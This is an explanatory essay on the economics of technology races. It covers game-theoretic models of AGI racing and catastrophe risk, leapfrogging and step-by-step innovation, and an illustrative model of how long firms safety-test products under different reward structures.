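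When each firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk of doom rises only if there are more firms than the critical number. With fewer firms, more resources may improve safety, according to UChicago Harris, because the firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. A cap on computing power could then delay AGI but make it less safe when it arrived.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies similar logic to the moment of deployment. Two players can each deploy AGI first, at a cost of I. AGI is worth V if it is safe, which happens with probability π, and otherwise both players lose D. If the player that deploys second gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

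Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels when a player compares the two. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. But deploying AGI has positive expected value only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy first despite expecting a net loss.

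With the same 60 percent chance of safety, a D of 200 and a deployment cost of 10, a player prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than about 17, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 150. If D doubles, the lower threshold stays the same and the upper one rises to about 283. A larger catastrophe therefore widens the range in which deployment is a mistake, without discouraging deployment. Sharing the prize can eliminate this range, but in the original example the follower would need about 47 percent of it.

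Differences in perceived safety can make the problem worse. If a player thinks its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent, then deploying first also reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 20. This is more than the deployment cost, so the player would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing.

The result depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that the other player deploys now with the same chance of safety, so waiting can't prevent or delay anything. If waiting led the rival to wait too, both could avoid the loss, or at least use the time to improve the odds of safety. Tan acknowledges earlier work in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the advantage of moving first. Players in that work choose whether to race before the race begins, while Tan assumes it is already under way.

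In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, so deploying earlier means taking less precaution. But the thresholds come from comparing payoffs only at the moment of deployment. They concern how soon a player stops preparing, and for a given chance of safety, they are the same however careful the player was beforehand.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Gan presents a numerical model of a race among three labs, from an AI that automates the engineering side of machine learning to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps that share for the whole race. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

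A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all three have at stake. Otherwise, each lab keeps its basic business and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

In Gan's model, three racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a rule that sets the same share of computing power for all three labs to maximize their combined payoff. Under that rule, they use only 0.06 percent for capability research, finish in 69 months and face a 6 percent probability of catastrophe.

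The labs race because each demands a lot in return for delay. Gan calculates how much another month must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. With N labs, a monthly interest rate of r, a contest sensitivity of κ (how strongly the prize depends on arriving early) and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's final value, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With Gan's numbers, this is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083. Under the common rule it is the interest rate, 0.0025, because the labs count all of the hazard and some lab gets the prize no matter how fast they go. The hazard externality accounts for 0.005 of the difference, since each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds. The contest for the prize accounts for the other 0.075.

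The two forces reinforce each other, so it doesn't follow that the contest causes over 90 percent of the danger. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard needs only a third as much reward to justify the same speed. Gan separates the forces by calculating what the labs would do if only one force were present.

| Forces present | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
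|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

If the contest is removed first, risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders. When Gan assumes a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75, the share is 69 percent if the contest is removed first, 20 percent if it is removed second, and 44 percent on average. The prize matters in all these cases, but how much it contributes depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is.

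More labs raise the danger in Gan's model too. Two racing labs devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research and face a 53 percent probability of catastrophe, while four devote as much as the model allows and face an 81 percent probability. Each added lab brings its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues spread a fixed pool of resources over more firms.

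The two models also suggest different results when one firm slows down. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's calibration, when one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and risk falls to 57 percent. This drop in risk is about a quarter of the one that the common rule achieves.

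Gan assumes several of the model's most important numbers. The 18 months, the 75 percent probability and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as illustrative. Gan also assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value and that computing power doubles every six months. Gan chose the contest sensitivity so that racing labs would pick a research share of exactly 50 percent. The model is therefore not evidence that real labs race this hard, but it shows how strong the reward for speed would have to be if they did. Halving the sensitivity cuts the research share to 8 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 49 percent.

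The model can't produce a final sprint, because labs can't change their research shares during the race and don't choose their safety share at all. Gan notes that letting labs adjust their shares or see who is ahead could change the speed of the race.

Gan assumes that the danger ends when the race does, for example because the final AI, if still under control, can help make its successors safe. This gives labs a safety reason to hurry, since finishing sooner shortens their exposure to dangerous systems. At the racing pace, an extra month of delay adds about 0.026 to the cumulative hazard through longer exposure, but lowers it by about 0.108 through what the labs learn about safety. If the systems stayed dangerous after the race, finishing sooner would no longer shorten the exposure, and the probabilities in the table would leave out any later risk.

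## Theory of leapfrogging for temporary profits

When a race can go on indefinitely, the winner of one round has to defend its lead in the next. The lead is worth only what the firm can earn before a rival replaces it. Firms rarely behave the same way throughout such a race, because their choices depend on who is ahead and by how much.

### What a temporary lead is worth

In Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model of creative destruction, one firm sells the best version of a product while researchers elsewhere look for a better one. Whoever finds it takes over the whole market and keeps it until the next discovery.

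Let π be the leader's flow profit, r the interest rate and λ the hazard rate at which rivals replace the leader. Over a short period, the firm's owner collects some profit but may lose the firm's whole value, V. For the firm to be as good an investment as a bank deposit of the same size, its profit minus the expected loss must equal the interest on V:

rV = π − λV

Rearranging gives the value of a lead:

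V = π / (r + λ)

The table applies this formula to a leader that earns $100 million a year.

| Average time before replacement | Replacement rate per year | Value at 5% interest | Value at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never replaced | 0 | $2,000 million | $1,000 million |
| 10 years | 0.1 | $667 million | $500 million |
| 2 years | 0.5 | $182 million | $167 million |
| 1 year | 1 | $95 million | $91 million |
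| 3 months | 4 | $24.7 million | $24.4 million |

A lead that lasts a year on average is worth slightly less than one year's profit. When rivals replace the leader quickly, the interest rate has little effect on the value of a lead.

The replacement rate depends on how much research rivals do, which depends on what they expect after they win. Suppose a laboratory costs $20 million a year to run and makes the next discovery at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year. It is worth running if a lead is worth at least $100 million. If investors expect four such laboratories to work on the following discovery, the new leader will face a replacement rate of 0.8, so its lead will be worth $118 million and the research is worth funding. If they expect six, the lead will be worth only $80 million, so the research is not worth funding.

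Research therefore needn't settle at a steady level, even in an economy where nothing else changes. Howitt and Aghion found that it can alternate between high and low from one innovation to the next. It can even stop if everyone expects so much research in the next round that winning this one isn't worthwhile.

### Who wins the next round

In Howitt and Aghion's model, the leader does no research. Suppose its current lead is worth $95 million and a lead with the next product would be worth $110 million. An outsider who discovers the next product gains $110 million, but the leader would gain only $15 million because the new product would replace its old one. Winning again also wouldn't protect the leader from being overtaken in the following round.

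Reinganum (1985), in *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, studied a sequence of innovations with one incumbent and several challengers. The incumbent has a temporary monopoly, but a more inventive challenger soon replaces it. The number of challengers alone would make this likely, since an incumbent that tried exactly as hard as each of four challengers would win the next round only one time in five.

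With just two firms, the leader may keep winning. In *The evolution of market structure when there is a sequence of innovations*, Vickers (1986) asked whether one firm becomes increasingly dominant or the lead keeps changing hands, a pattern he called "action-reaction". The answer depends on how the firms compete once their products are on sale.

We can partly explain why by treating each round as an auction for the next patent, in which the firm with more to gain bids more. Suppose the firms compete fiercely on price, so that a narrow lead earns $10 million, a wide lead earns $30 million and the firm behind earns nothing. Winning the patent would give the leader a wide lead but put the follower only narrowly ahead. Counting only this round's profits, the leader would bid up to $30 million and the follower only up to $10 million, so the leader wins and gets further ahead.

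Now suppose competition is less intense. If the leader wins, it earns $16 million and the follower earns $6 million. If the follower wins, it earns $15 million and the former leader still earns $9 million. The leader would bid at most $7 million and the follower $9 million, so the follower wins the patent and takes the lead. In both cases, the patent goes to the firm whose win gives the two firms the larger combined profit.

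Fierce price competition doesn't guarantee dominance, however. *Sequential Product Innovation and Industry Evolution* (Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph, 1987) models a series of auctions for better versions of a product, and gives conditions for both dominance and leapfrogging when firms compete on price. *Market Leadership with a Sequence of History Dependent Patent Races* (Delbono, 1989) extends Vickers's model to allow for firms' past innovations and for improvements too small to let the innovator overtake. The leader can then either pull away or gradually lose its advantage.

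A race for temporary profits can therefore end in a lasting monopoly if each victory makes the next one easier, even though no single round offers a decisive prize.

### When a follower has to catch up first

In Howitt and Aghion's model, a challenger leapfrogs the leader with one discovery. In 2001 Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers published a model of step-by-step innovation, in which a follower has to catch up with the leader before it can compete for the lead. Firms in this model spend some time "neck and neck", selling equally good products. During that time, their main reason to innovate is to escape that competition.

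An example shows how effort changes with the gap. Two firms sell competing products. When they are level, a price war limits each to $6 million a year. When one is a step ahead, it earns $24 million a year and the other earns nothing. The leader can't get two steps ahead, because the follower could then copy the leader's previous product for free. A firm pays $50x² million a year to complete steps at a hazard rate of x per year. The interest rate is 5 percent.

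Losing the lead now means falling back to a tie, which is better than losing everything. If a tie is worth U, the formula for the value of a lead becomes

V = (π + λU) / (r + λ)

Solving for all the positions together gives the following results.

| Position | Profit per year | Effort (steps per year) | Research spending per year | Value of the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (each firm) | $6 million | 0.55 | $15.2 million | $110 million |
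| One step ahead | $24 million | 0 | 0 | $165 million |
| One step behind | 0 | 0.29 | $4.1 million | $81 million |

Firms that are level spend more than twice what they earn, hoping to get ahead. One of them succeeds after about eleven months on average. The new leader then stops its research, and the follower takes an average of three and a half years to catch up. The firms' combined research spending falls from $30.5 million a year to $4.1 million, then rises again when they draw level. The race never ends, but the firms are level only about a fifth of the time, so short bursts of heavy research alternate with long periods of much lower spending.

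Milder competition evens out effort slightly. If each firm earns $10 million when they are level, it has less to gain from pulling ahead, so its effort in a tie falls to 0.48. The follower has more to gain from catching up, so its effort rises to 0.31.

### Why a leader may work harder than its rival

The leader stops work in this example only because it can't increase its lead. If research also helps it stay ahead, it may work harder than its rival. In *A Theory of Rivalry*, Rasmusen (1989) called the question of which one works harder the "Avis question", after the car-rental firm's motto about trying harder. In his model, each of two players is ahead, level or behind, and effort raises the chance of improving or keeping a position. Both players try hardest when they are level. When one is ahead, it tries harder than the other in every period except the last, when their efforts are equal.

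The reason is that competition is costly when the players are level. A follower that catches up earns more but then bears the cost of competing hard, while a leader that stays ahead keeps its profit and avoids that cost. In the last period there are no later costs, so each player cares only about the gain or loss from a change of position, which is the same for both. Rasmusen abandoned the paper because many similar ones were appearing, but the same mechanism appears in published work.

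Liu, Mian and Sufi (2019), in *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth*, give an example of a race in which a two-step lead is permanent. A leader earns 1 per period whether it is one or two steps ahead, level firms earn ½ each, and a follower earns nothing. Completing steps at rate x costs x²/2. Taking a second step ahead therefore doesn't raise a leader's profit per period, but it makes that profit permanent.

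Solving their equations at different interest rates gives these efforts, where a period may last several years.

| Interest rate per period | One step ahead | Level (each firm) | One step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 1.80 | 1.87 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 7.59 | 7.61 | 3.84 |

When the interest rate is 50 percent, the follower works slightly harder than the leader, but when it is 5 percent, the leader works about twice as hard as the follower. A permanent lead is worth 2 at the higher rate and 20 at the lower one, so patient firms treat it almost as a single prize. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between the leader's and the follower's efforts grows without limit as the interest rate approaches zero.

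The result holds only if followers catch up one step at a time. If a follower could leapfrog the leader from any distance, a long lead would offer little extra protection. Liu and colleagues argue that gradual progress is normal in most industries, but whether the result applies to a particular industry depends on how its followers catch up.

Evidence from real firms partly contradicts this picture. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three empirical studies in which being a challenger strengthened a firm's incentive to innovate and being on the defensive weakened it. These results fit Reinganum's incumbents better than they fit a leader that works harder than everyone else.

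### Competition can be fiercest when firms are far apart

In all the examples so far, both firms work hardest when they are level, but *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) shows that a close race doesn't always produce the most haste. In its model, two firms innovate repeatedly, chance affects their progress, and the state of the race is the difference between the number of innovations each has made. Firms invest in two situations. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to leave its rival behind and secure a durable lead. A firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to stop its rival from getting out of reach.

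The example from Liu and colleagues can produce a similar effect if the profits change. Suppose each firm earns ½ until one of them is two steps ahead, and the interest rate is 50 percent. A one-step lead then earns no extra profit, but it puts the leader one success away from a permanent monopoly. The leader's effort is 0.75, compared with 0.40 when the firms are level. The follower's effort is 0.39, nearly the same as in a tie, because it would lose all future profits if it fell another step behind. Their combined effort is 1.14 when one firm is a step ahead and 0.80 when they are level.

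How hard a firm works depends on how much the next step would change its prospects. In a price war, breaking a tie changes them most, but if customers hardly notice a small difference in quality and abandon a product that is two generations old, the biggest change comes from turning a small lead into a large one. Knowing only that two firms are close is therefore not enough to tell how hard they are working.

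### Gambling when nobody can finish

Firms can also choose how much risk to take with a fixed research budget. In a contest that ends, a follower gambles because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. If the contest has no end, a follower may still gamble because its profits can't fall much further.

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) gives the example of two laboratories trying to make a better superconductor. Each picks one of two ceramics to test. If both pick the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them doesn't change, but if they pick different ones, one may succeed alone. The leader therefore wants to test the same ceramic as the follower, while the follower wants to test a different one.

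The difference comes from the profits at stake. Suppose the leader earns $100 million a year, the follower earns nothing, and two firms that are level earn $50 million each. Each ceramic works half the time, and neither laboratory can predict which one the other will pick. So in any month, the gap has a one in eight chance of moving one step in a given direction. With an interest rate of 0.625 percent a month, the positions have the following values, expressed as steady yearly incomes of equal worth.

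| Position | Equivalent steady income per year |
|---|---|
| Two steps ahead | $68 million |
| One step ahead | $60 million |
| Level | $50 million |
| One step behind | $40 million |
| Two steps behind | $32 million |

A firm that is one step ahead would gain $8 million a year from another step but lose $10 million from a tie, so it dislikes a 50-50 gamble between the two. A firm one step behind would gain $10 million from drawing level and lose $8 million from falling further back, so it likes the same gamble. The leader's profit is already at the maximum and can only fall in future, while the follower's is at the minimum and can only rise.

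The follower will even accept a somewhat worse project to be different from the leader. In Cabral's model, if one research path is slightly more promising, the follower takes it less often than the leader does, so the gap tends to grow. If one path is much better, both firms take it. Cabral compares the two-firm case to a sailing race between two boats, where the leader can protect its position by covering the other boat's moves. The best strategy is much more complicated with more boats, and he suspects the same is true of research races with more than two firms.

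Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, let firms choose directly how much risk to take. Their choices affect how widely the gap between them varies, but not its average change. A firm's flow profit rises with its lead, up to a limit. Patient firms play safe when far enough ahead and gamble when far enough behind.

Patience matters because it makes a firm look beyond its next profit. A very impatient firm compares only the profits one step ahead and one step behind. A very impatient leader would gamble too if another step would raise its profit a lot and a setback would lower it only a little.

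Cabral and Anderson also give a condition under which both firms gamble when neither is far ahead, so that one of them soon becomes dominant. Two identical firms meet this condition if their combined profit is lowest when they are level. For example, suppose a price war cuts each firm's profit in a tie from $50 million to $10 million, and everything else in the last example stays the same. A tie is then equivalent to a steady income of $45.6 million a year, being one step ahead to $56.4 million, and being one step behind to $36.4 million. A firm would gain about $11 million a year by getting ahead and lose about $9 million by falling behind, so both firms want the tie to break, even though each is as likely to fall behind as to get ahead.

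Research costs can also lead followers to try long shots. In Andrews (2016), *Two Ways to the Top*, a firm can choose between a standard method and a "crazy" one. The standard method becomes more expensive as a firm falls further behind. The crazy method is less likely to work, but it costs the same however far behind the firm is. A follower switches to the crazy method once the gap is large enough.

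### What these choices imply for safety

Most of these models use Markov perfect equilibria, in which firms' actions depend only on the current state, so firms that return to a tie after five years do what they did in the last tie. If one also adds safety testing to the model and lets it depend on the same state, a firm that cuts testing in one tie will cut it in every tie. This is the formal basis for predicting chronic corner-cutting. The models also have no final generation in which firms could concentrate their corner-cutting.

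The repetition is partly an assumption, though. Under a Markov strategy that depends only on the gap between firms, a firm cannot become more careful after an accident, or keep its standards high for as long as its rival does the same. Pressure on safety also recurs at the same level only if the rest of the state, such as profits and testing costs, repeats. If profits double with each generation while the cost of testing stays the same, a month's delay costs more every time, and the pressure grows.

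Even where the state repeats, precaution may fall short by different amounts at different releases. In the step-by-step example, competitive pressure is intense for about a year and weak for the next three or four. A fair test for chronic corner-cutting would therefore compare releases a firm made from similar positions, such as two releases when it was level with its main rival.

The models differ on which position is most dangerous. If haste reduces testing, the step-by-step example suggests that level firms are the bigger risk, while Hörner's results also point to leaders trying to make their lead permanent. If technical gambles are the main concern, followers are the bigger risk because they are more likely to gamble, although a price war can make both firms do so.

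A firm's position also affects how much it would lose from its own accident. In the step-by-step example, an accident that put a firm out of business would cost a leader $165 million and a follower $81 million, so the leader has more reason to prevent one. Faster replacement weakens this motive by lowering the value of a lead, but it also reduces the reward for rushing to win the next round. The formula for the value of a lead doesn't show which effect is larger.

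None of these models includes harm to outsiders, so their results on effort and gambling don't show that firms endanger anyone else. Showing that would require a model in which extra speed or technical risk raises the chance of an accident. The AI models with disaster risk add this link.

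## A worked comparison of safety testing under the two reward structures

The leapfrogging models explain how hard firms work and when they gamble, but they don't include safety testing. The model below puts the same testing decision into both kinds of race, so the races differ only in what a day's delay costs the firm. The model and all its numbers are invented for illustration.

### How long one firm tests

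A firm has finished a product and can release it at once or test it for s days first. If it doesn't test, the chance of a serious accident is 10 percent. Each day of testing removes about 5 percent of the remaining risk, so after s days the chance is

p·e^(−ks)

where p is 10 percent and k is 0.05 a day. Two weeks of testing halve the risk, and 46 days reduce it to 1 percent. An accident costs the firm L, which is $4 billion.

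One more day of testing is worth kpL·e^(−ks) to the firm. That is $20 million at first, about $10 million after two weeks and $2 million after 46 days. The firm tests until this value falls to the reward it would lose by waiting another day. If a day's delay always costs the same amount, c, the firm tests for

s = ln(kpL / c) / k

days. If c is $20 million or more, it doesn't test at all.

Software engineers have long used rules of this form. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) describes one that Goel and Okumoto proposed around 1980. In their model, testing uncovers faults at an exponentially declining rate, a fault costs more to fix after release than before, and each day of testing costs money. The best testing time is again a logarithm, and if testing or delay costs too much, the best plan is to release the software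 untested. In *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), the cost of testing can include business lost because testing continued. In a race, that loss depends on the rivals.

### When the reward decays during testing

Suppose the product would earn $600 million in rent over its lifetime if the firm released it today. Rivals keep improving their own products, so the remaining rent shrinks by 0.5 percent a day, whether or not the firm has released anything. A day's delay then costs $3 million at first, and slightly less each day after that because there is less rent left to lose. With a total rent of R and a decay rate of d, the firm stops testing when

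kpL·e^(−ks) = dR·e^(−ds)

which gives, as long as k is larger than d,

s = ln(kpL / dR) / (k − d)

With these numbers, the firm tests for about 42 days and releases a product with a 1.2 percent risk of an accident. If the rent decays by 2 percent a day, the firm tests for only 17 days and the risk is 4.3 percent. If later products have the same numbers, the shortfall in testing recurs at every release.

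This comparison changes both the decay rate and the starting rent, so it doesn't show that faster decay alone means less testing. A rent that decays four times as fast can total $600 million only if it starts four times as high, at $12 million a day instead of $3 million. If the first day's rent stays at $3 million, faster decay reduces the total to $150 million. The firm then tests for 63 days, longer than it did with slow decay, and the risk falls to 0.4 percent. It tests longer because it has less to gain by hurrying, and little rent is left to lose after a few weeks.

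So if AI models go out of date faster than they used to, that alone isn't enough to predict less testing. The prediction also depends on whether a new model earns more per day while it is ahead.

### When the reward decays only after release

Drug patents are a real example of a reward that decays during testing. According to NBER's *Do Fixed Patent Terms Distort Innovation?*, a digest of research by Budish, Roin and Williams, a patent usually lasts 20 years, and drug companies file when they invent a drug rather than when they first sell it. Long clinical trials therefore use up part of the patent term. An invention that took more than 20 years to reach the market would get effectively no protection.

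Other rewards may start to decay only when the firm releases the product, if rivals can catch up only by studying it. The $600 million is then still there after a month of testing, and delay costs only interest, about $0.16 million a day at 10 percent a year. The firm tests for about 97 days, which lowers the risk to 0.08 percent. How fast the rent decays after release makes no difference, provided the total is the same.

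*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026, a preprint without peer review) finds a similarly large gap in a model where AI products become both better and safer with development time. A developer without a rival loses only interest by waiting, so it waits until the product's value grows no faster than the interest rate. With two developers, the first to release gets a larger share of the market. In Qi's main example, that share is 70 percent, and competition moves the release from 2.4 units of time to 0.38, when the product has reached about 32 percent of its maximum quality instead of 91 percent.

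Most products probably fall between the two cases, because rivals make some progress independently and some by imitation. The more rivals rely on imitation, the less a firm loses by testing, even in a market where no lead lasts long.

### When one firm takes everything

Now suppose the first firm to finish gets a prize worth $100 billion and the race ends. While one firm tests, its rival may win. The expected cost of a day's delay is the rival's chance of winning that day multiplied by $100 billion.

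If the rival has a 0.001 percent chance each day, delay costs $1 million a day, and the firm tests for about 60 days, which leaves a risk of 0.5 percent. If the rival's daily chance is 0.1 percent, delay costs $100 million a day. That is five times what the first day of testing is worth, so the firm releases the product untested.

The firm does no testing once the rival's daily chance of winning reaches 0.02 percent. At that rate, the rival would take nearly 14 years on average to win. Such a small chance is enough to end testing only because this example sets the prize at 25 times the cost of an accident.

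| Reward | Cost of the first day's delay | Testing | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million, decaying 0.5% a day | $3 million | 42 days | 1.2% |
| $600 million, decaying 2% a day | $12 million | 17 days | 4.3% |
| $150 million, decaying 2% a day | $3 million | 63 days | 0.4% |
| $600 million, decaying only after release | $0.16 million | 97 days | 0.08% |
| $100 billion prize, rival's daily chance 0.001% | $1 million | 60 days | 0.5% |
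| $100 billion prize, rival's daily chance 0.1% | $100 million | None | 10% |

Most of the differences in the table come from the cost of delay, which can be low or high in either kind of race. The kind of race also affects how that cost changes as the firm waits. If the rival's daily chance of winning the prize were 0.012 percent, the first day's delay would cost $12 million, the same as with a $600 million rent that decays by 2 percent a day. But the firm would test for only 10 days, compared with 17 for the decaying rent. The rent shrinks as the firm waits, so each further day of delay costs less, whereas the prize stays the same size until somebody wins it.

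### Twelve releases

To compare cutting corners on safety testing throughout a race with cutting them only near the end, suppose each race has twelve releases. Suppose too that an accident at one release doesn't stop the race or affect the chance of an accident at another.

In the continuing race, the rent decays by 2 percent a day and the firm tests each release for 17 days. Each of the twelve releases then carries a 4.3 percent risk of an accident, so the chance of at least one is 41 percent. In the single-prize race, the first eleven releases are steps towards the decisive product, and delaying any of them delays the whole project. The rival's daily chance of winning is 0.001 percent until the last release, when it rises to 0.1 percent. The firm tests each of the first eleven products for 60 days and doesn't test the twelfth. The chance of at least one accident is 15 percent, and most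 of that risk comes from the final release.

With these numbers, the repeated small shortfalls are more dangerous than the single large one. But it doesn't take much to reverse the ranking:

- If the rent decays by 0.5 percent a day, the continuing race has a 14 percent chance of an accident, slightly less than the single-prize race.
- If the rival's daily chance during the first eleven releases is 0.01 percent, which still means an average wait of 27 years, the firm tests each product for only two weeks. The single-prize race then has a 49 percent chance of an accident.
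- If the twelfth product is four times as dangerous when untested, the firm in the continuing race responds by testing it for 63 days, and its total risk is 39 percent. The firm in the single-prize race still doesn't test it, because the first day of testing would be worth $80 million and cost $100 million. Its total risk rises to 43 percent.

The last sprint is also an assumption, because nothing in the model makes the rival's chance of winning jump before the twelfth release. It might jump if progress accumulates towards a visible finish, as in the multi-stage patent races. If the rival's chance were 0.1 percent a day throughout, as in a race without memory, the firm competing for a single prize would cut corners chronically. It would never test, and the chance of at least one accident would be 72 percent.

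### Future profit as a reason to test

A firm that has an accident loses future business, among other losses. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when the threat of losing future business is enough to make a firm keep its promises about quality. In their model, customers can't fully judge a product before buying it, and no court will enforce the seller's promises. A firm can charge the price of a good product and deliver a poor one, but every customer then finds out and stops paying for that firm's promises of quality.

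Losing customers is a punishment only if selling to them is profitable. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest firm earns nothing extra in future, so it does better by cheating once. Customers expect this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality, and nobody supplies anything better. High quality survives only if the price includes a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money" paid by customers. The firm stays honest as long as

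one-time gain from cheating / honest profit per period < (1 + r) / r

where r is the interest rate over the time between purchases. If r is 5 percent, honesty pays unless cheating would bring in at least 21 times the profit of an honest period. If r is 50 percent, three times is enough to tempt the firm. Customers who buy often therefore have more influence over quality than customers who buy once a decade. Klein and Leffler add that a firm that expects its sales to grow needs a smaller premium, because it has more to lose.

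The same reasoning, which economists have also applied to banks, applies to L in the testing model. Suppose that $2 billion of the $4 billion is compensation and repairs, and the rest is the continuation value the firm loses because an accident drives it out of business. A firm that earns $1.1 billion a year has a continuation value of $2 billion if the interest rate is 5 percent and it expects to keep its position for two years on average. The table shows what happens if it expects to keep its position for a shorter or longer time, while the rent from the current product still decays by 2 percent a day.

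| Average time before replacement | Continuation value | Total cost of an accident (L) | Testing | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | $0.8 billion | $2.8 billion | 5 days | 7.7% |
| 2 years | $2 billion | $4 billion | 17 days | 4.3% |
| 7.5 years | $6 billion | $8 billion | 40 days | 1.3% |

A firm that expects to be replaced soon tests less because it has less to protect. In a real market, this effect is likely to coincide with faster decay of the rent. If the rent decays by 0.5 percent a day and L is $8 billion, the firm tests for 58 days. If decay speeds up to 2 percent a day and L falls to $2.8 billion, it tests for five days. The drop was smaller in the earlier comparison, from 42 days to 17, because L stayed at $4 billion.

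Future profits make a firm without a rival more careful only to the extent that an accident would put those profits at risk. Suppose a monopolist expects its new product to earn $12 million a day forever. Each day of delay costs it a full day's income, so if an accident costs $4 billion, the monopolist tests for only about 10 days, less than the firm whose rent decays by 2 percent a day. If an accident would also destroy the future income, which is worth about $44 billion today at an interest rate of 10 percent a year, the monopolist tests for about 60 days.

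The same is true of a single prize. The firm released its product untested when its rival had a 0.1 percent daily chance of winning. It expected to pay $4 billion if there was an accident but still keep the $100 billion prize. If it would also lose the prize, as happens after a disaster in the racing-to-the-precipice model, it would test for about 33 days.

In Klein and Leffler's model, a known final date removes a firm's incentive to be honest. If everyone knows when the firm will close, it has no reason to be honest in its last period, so customers won't pay a premium then. Without that premium, the firm has no reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the start. If customers know only that the firm will close some day, a premium can still keep it honest.

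In the testing model, this can produce a last sprint even without a decisive prize. If a firm in a continuing race knows it is making its last product, it has no future profit to protect, so an accident would cost it only $2 billion. With 2 percent decay, the first day of testing is worth $10 million but costs $12 million, so the firm skips testing, though it tested each of its earlier products for 17 days.

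Fierce competition doesn't always remove the incentive for quality. Klein and Leffler argue that when high prices attract new firms, competitors may spend the extra profit on things like advertising and expensive signs. This spending acts as collateral, since a firm that loses its customers can't resell its reputation or logo.

The mechanism is weaker for safety testing than for the quality problems in Klein and Leffler's model, where customers always find out when a firm cheats. If a firm skips its safety tests, customers may find out only if there is an accident. Skipping all 17 days of testing saves the firm in the table about $173 million in rent and raises its risk by 5.7 percentage points. With $2 billion of future profit at stake, the extra risk costs it only $115 million in expected future profit, less than it saves. The firm keeps testing because it would also have to pay for the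 damage from an accident.

### What the model leaves out

This comparison assumes that the firm has to find problems before release or not at all. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) instead models software that a firm can repair after selling it. With competition, the firm that offers customers more value releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but then invests more in patches. *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* finds that if a firm keeps testing after release, it can be best to release earlier with more undetected bugs, and the expected number of failures in use can still fall. Short testing before release is therefore weak evidence of corner-cutting if most faults are mild and easy to patch, but patching helps much less if the first failure is the $4 billion accident.

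The model also leaves out improvements in testing methods. Suppose a better method doubles k to 0.1 a day, while the rent decays by 2 percent a day. If the firm still tested for 17 days, risk would fall from 4.3 percent to 1.8 percent. But the firm now stops after 15 days, so risk falls only to 2.2 percent. Gan finds a larger effect of this kind in the simulated race between three AI labs. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs speed up in response, so it falls only to 66 percent.

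The decay rate and the rival's chance of winning are fixed in this comparison, so rivals don't react to what the firm does. In a real race, each firm's early releases reduce the rent the others can expect, which may make them release earlier too. Qi's model includes a reaction of this kind, and its release date moves so far forward because a rival might release first.

The most serious omission is harm to outsiders, because L includes only the firm's own losses. Suppose an accident also does $36 billion of damage that the firm never pays for. With 2 percent decay, the firm still stops testing after 17 days, because another day would cost it slightly more than it would gain. That day would reduce outsiders' expected losses by $77 million. If the firm had to pay the full $40 billion, it would test for 94 days.

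In Qi's main example, by contrast, the harm that developers ignore accounts for less than 1 percent of society's total loss, and the rush to release first accounts for the rest. The ignored harm adds so little because the improvements customers pay for also make the product safer, so a developer without a rival waits almost as long as would be best for society. The result wouldn't apply to a danger that customers don't notice or care about.

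In the model, every dollar of lost reward is also a reason not to test, which is correct for the firm but not for society. If a rival wins the $100 billion prize while the firm is testing, the rival has the money instead. If a decaying rent shrinks because competitors offer better products or lower prices, customers gain some of what the firm loses. Delay does harm people waiting for the product, and Arora and colleagues find that a software monopolist releases later than is best for society. But that harm has no fixed relation to the $12 million or $100 million a day that determines how long the firm tests.

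## Theory of AI races with continuing profits

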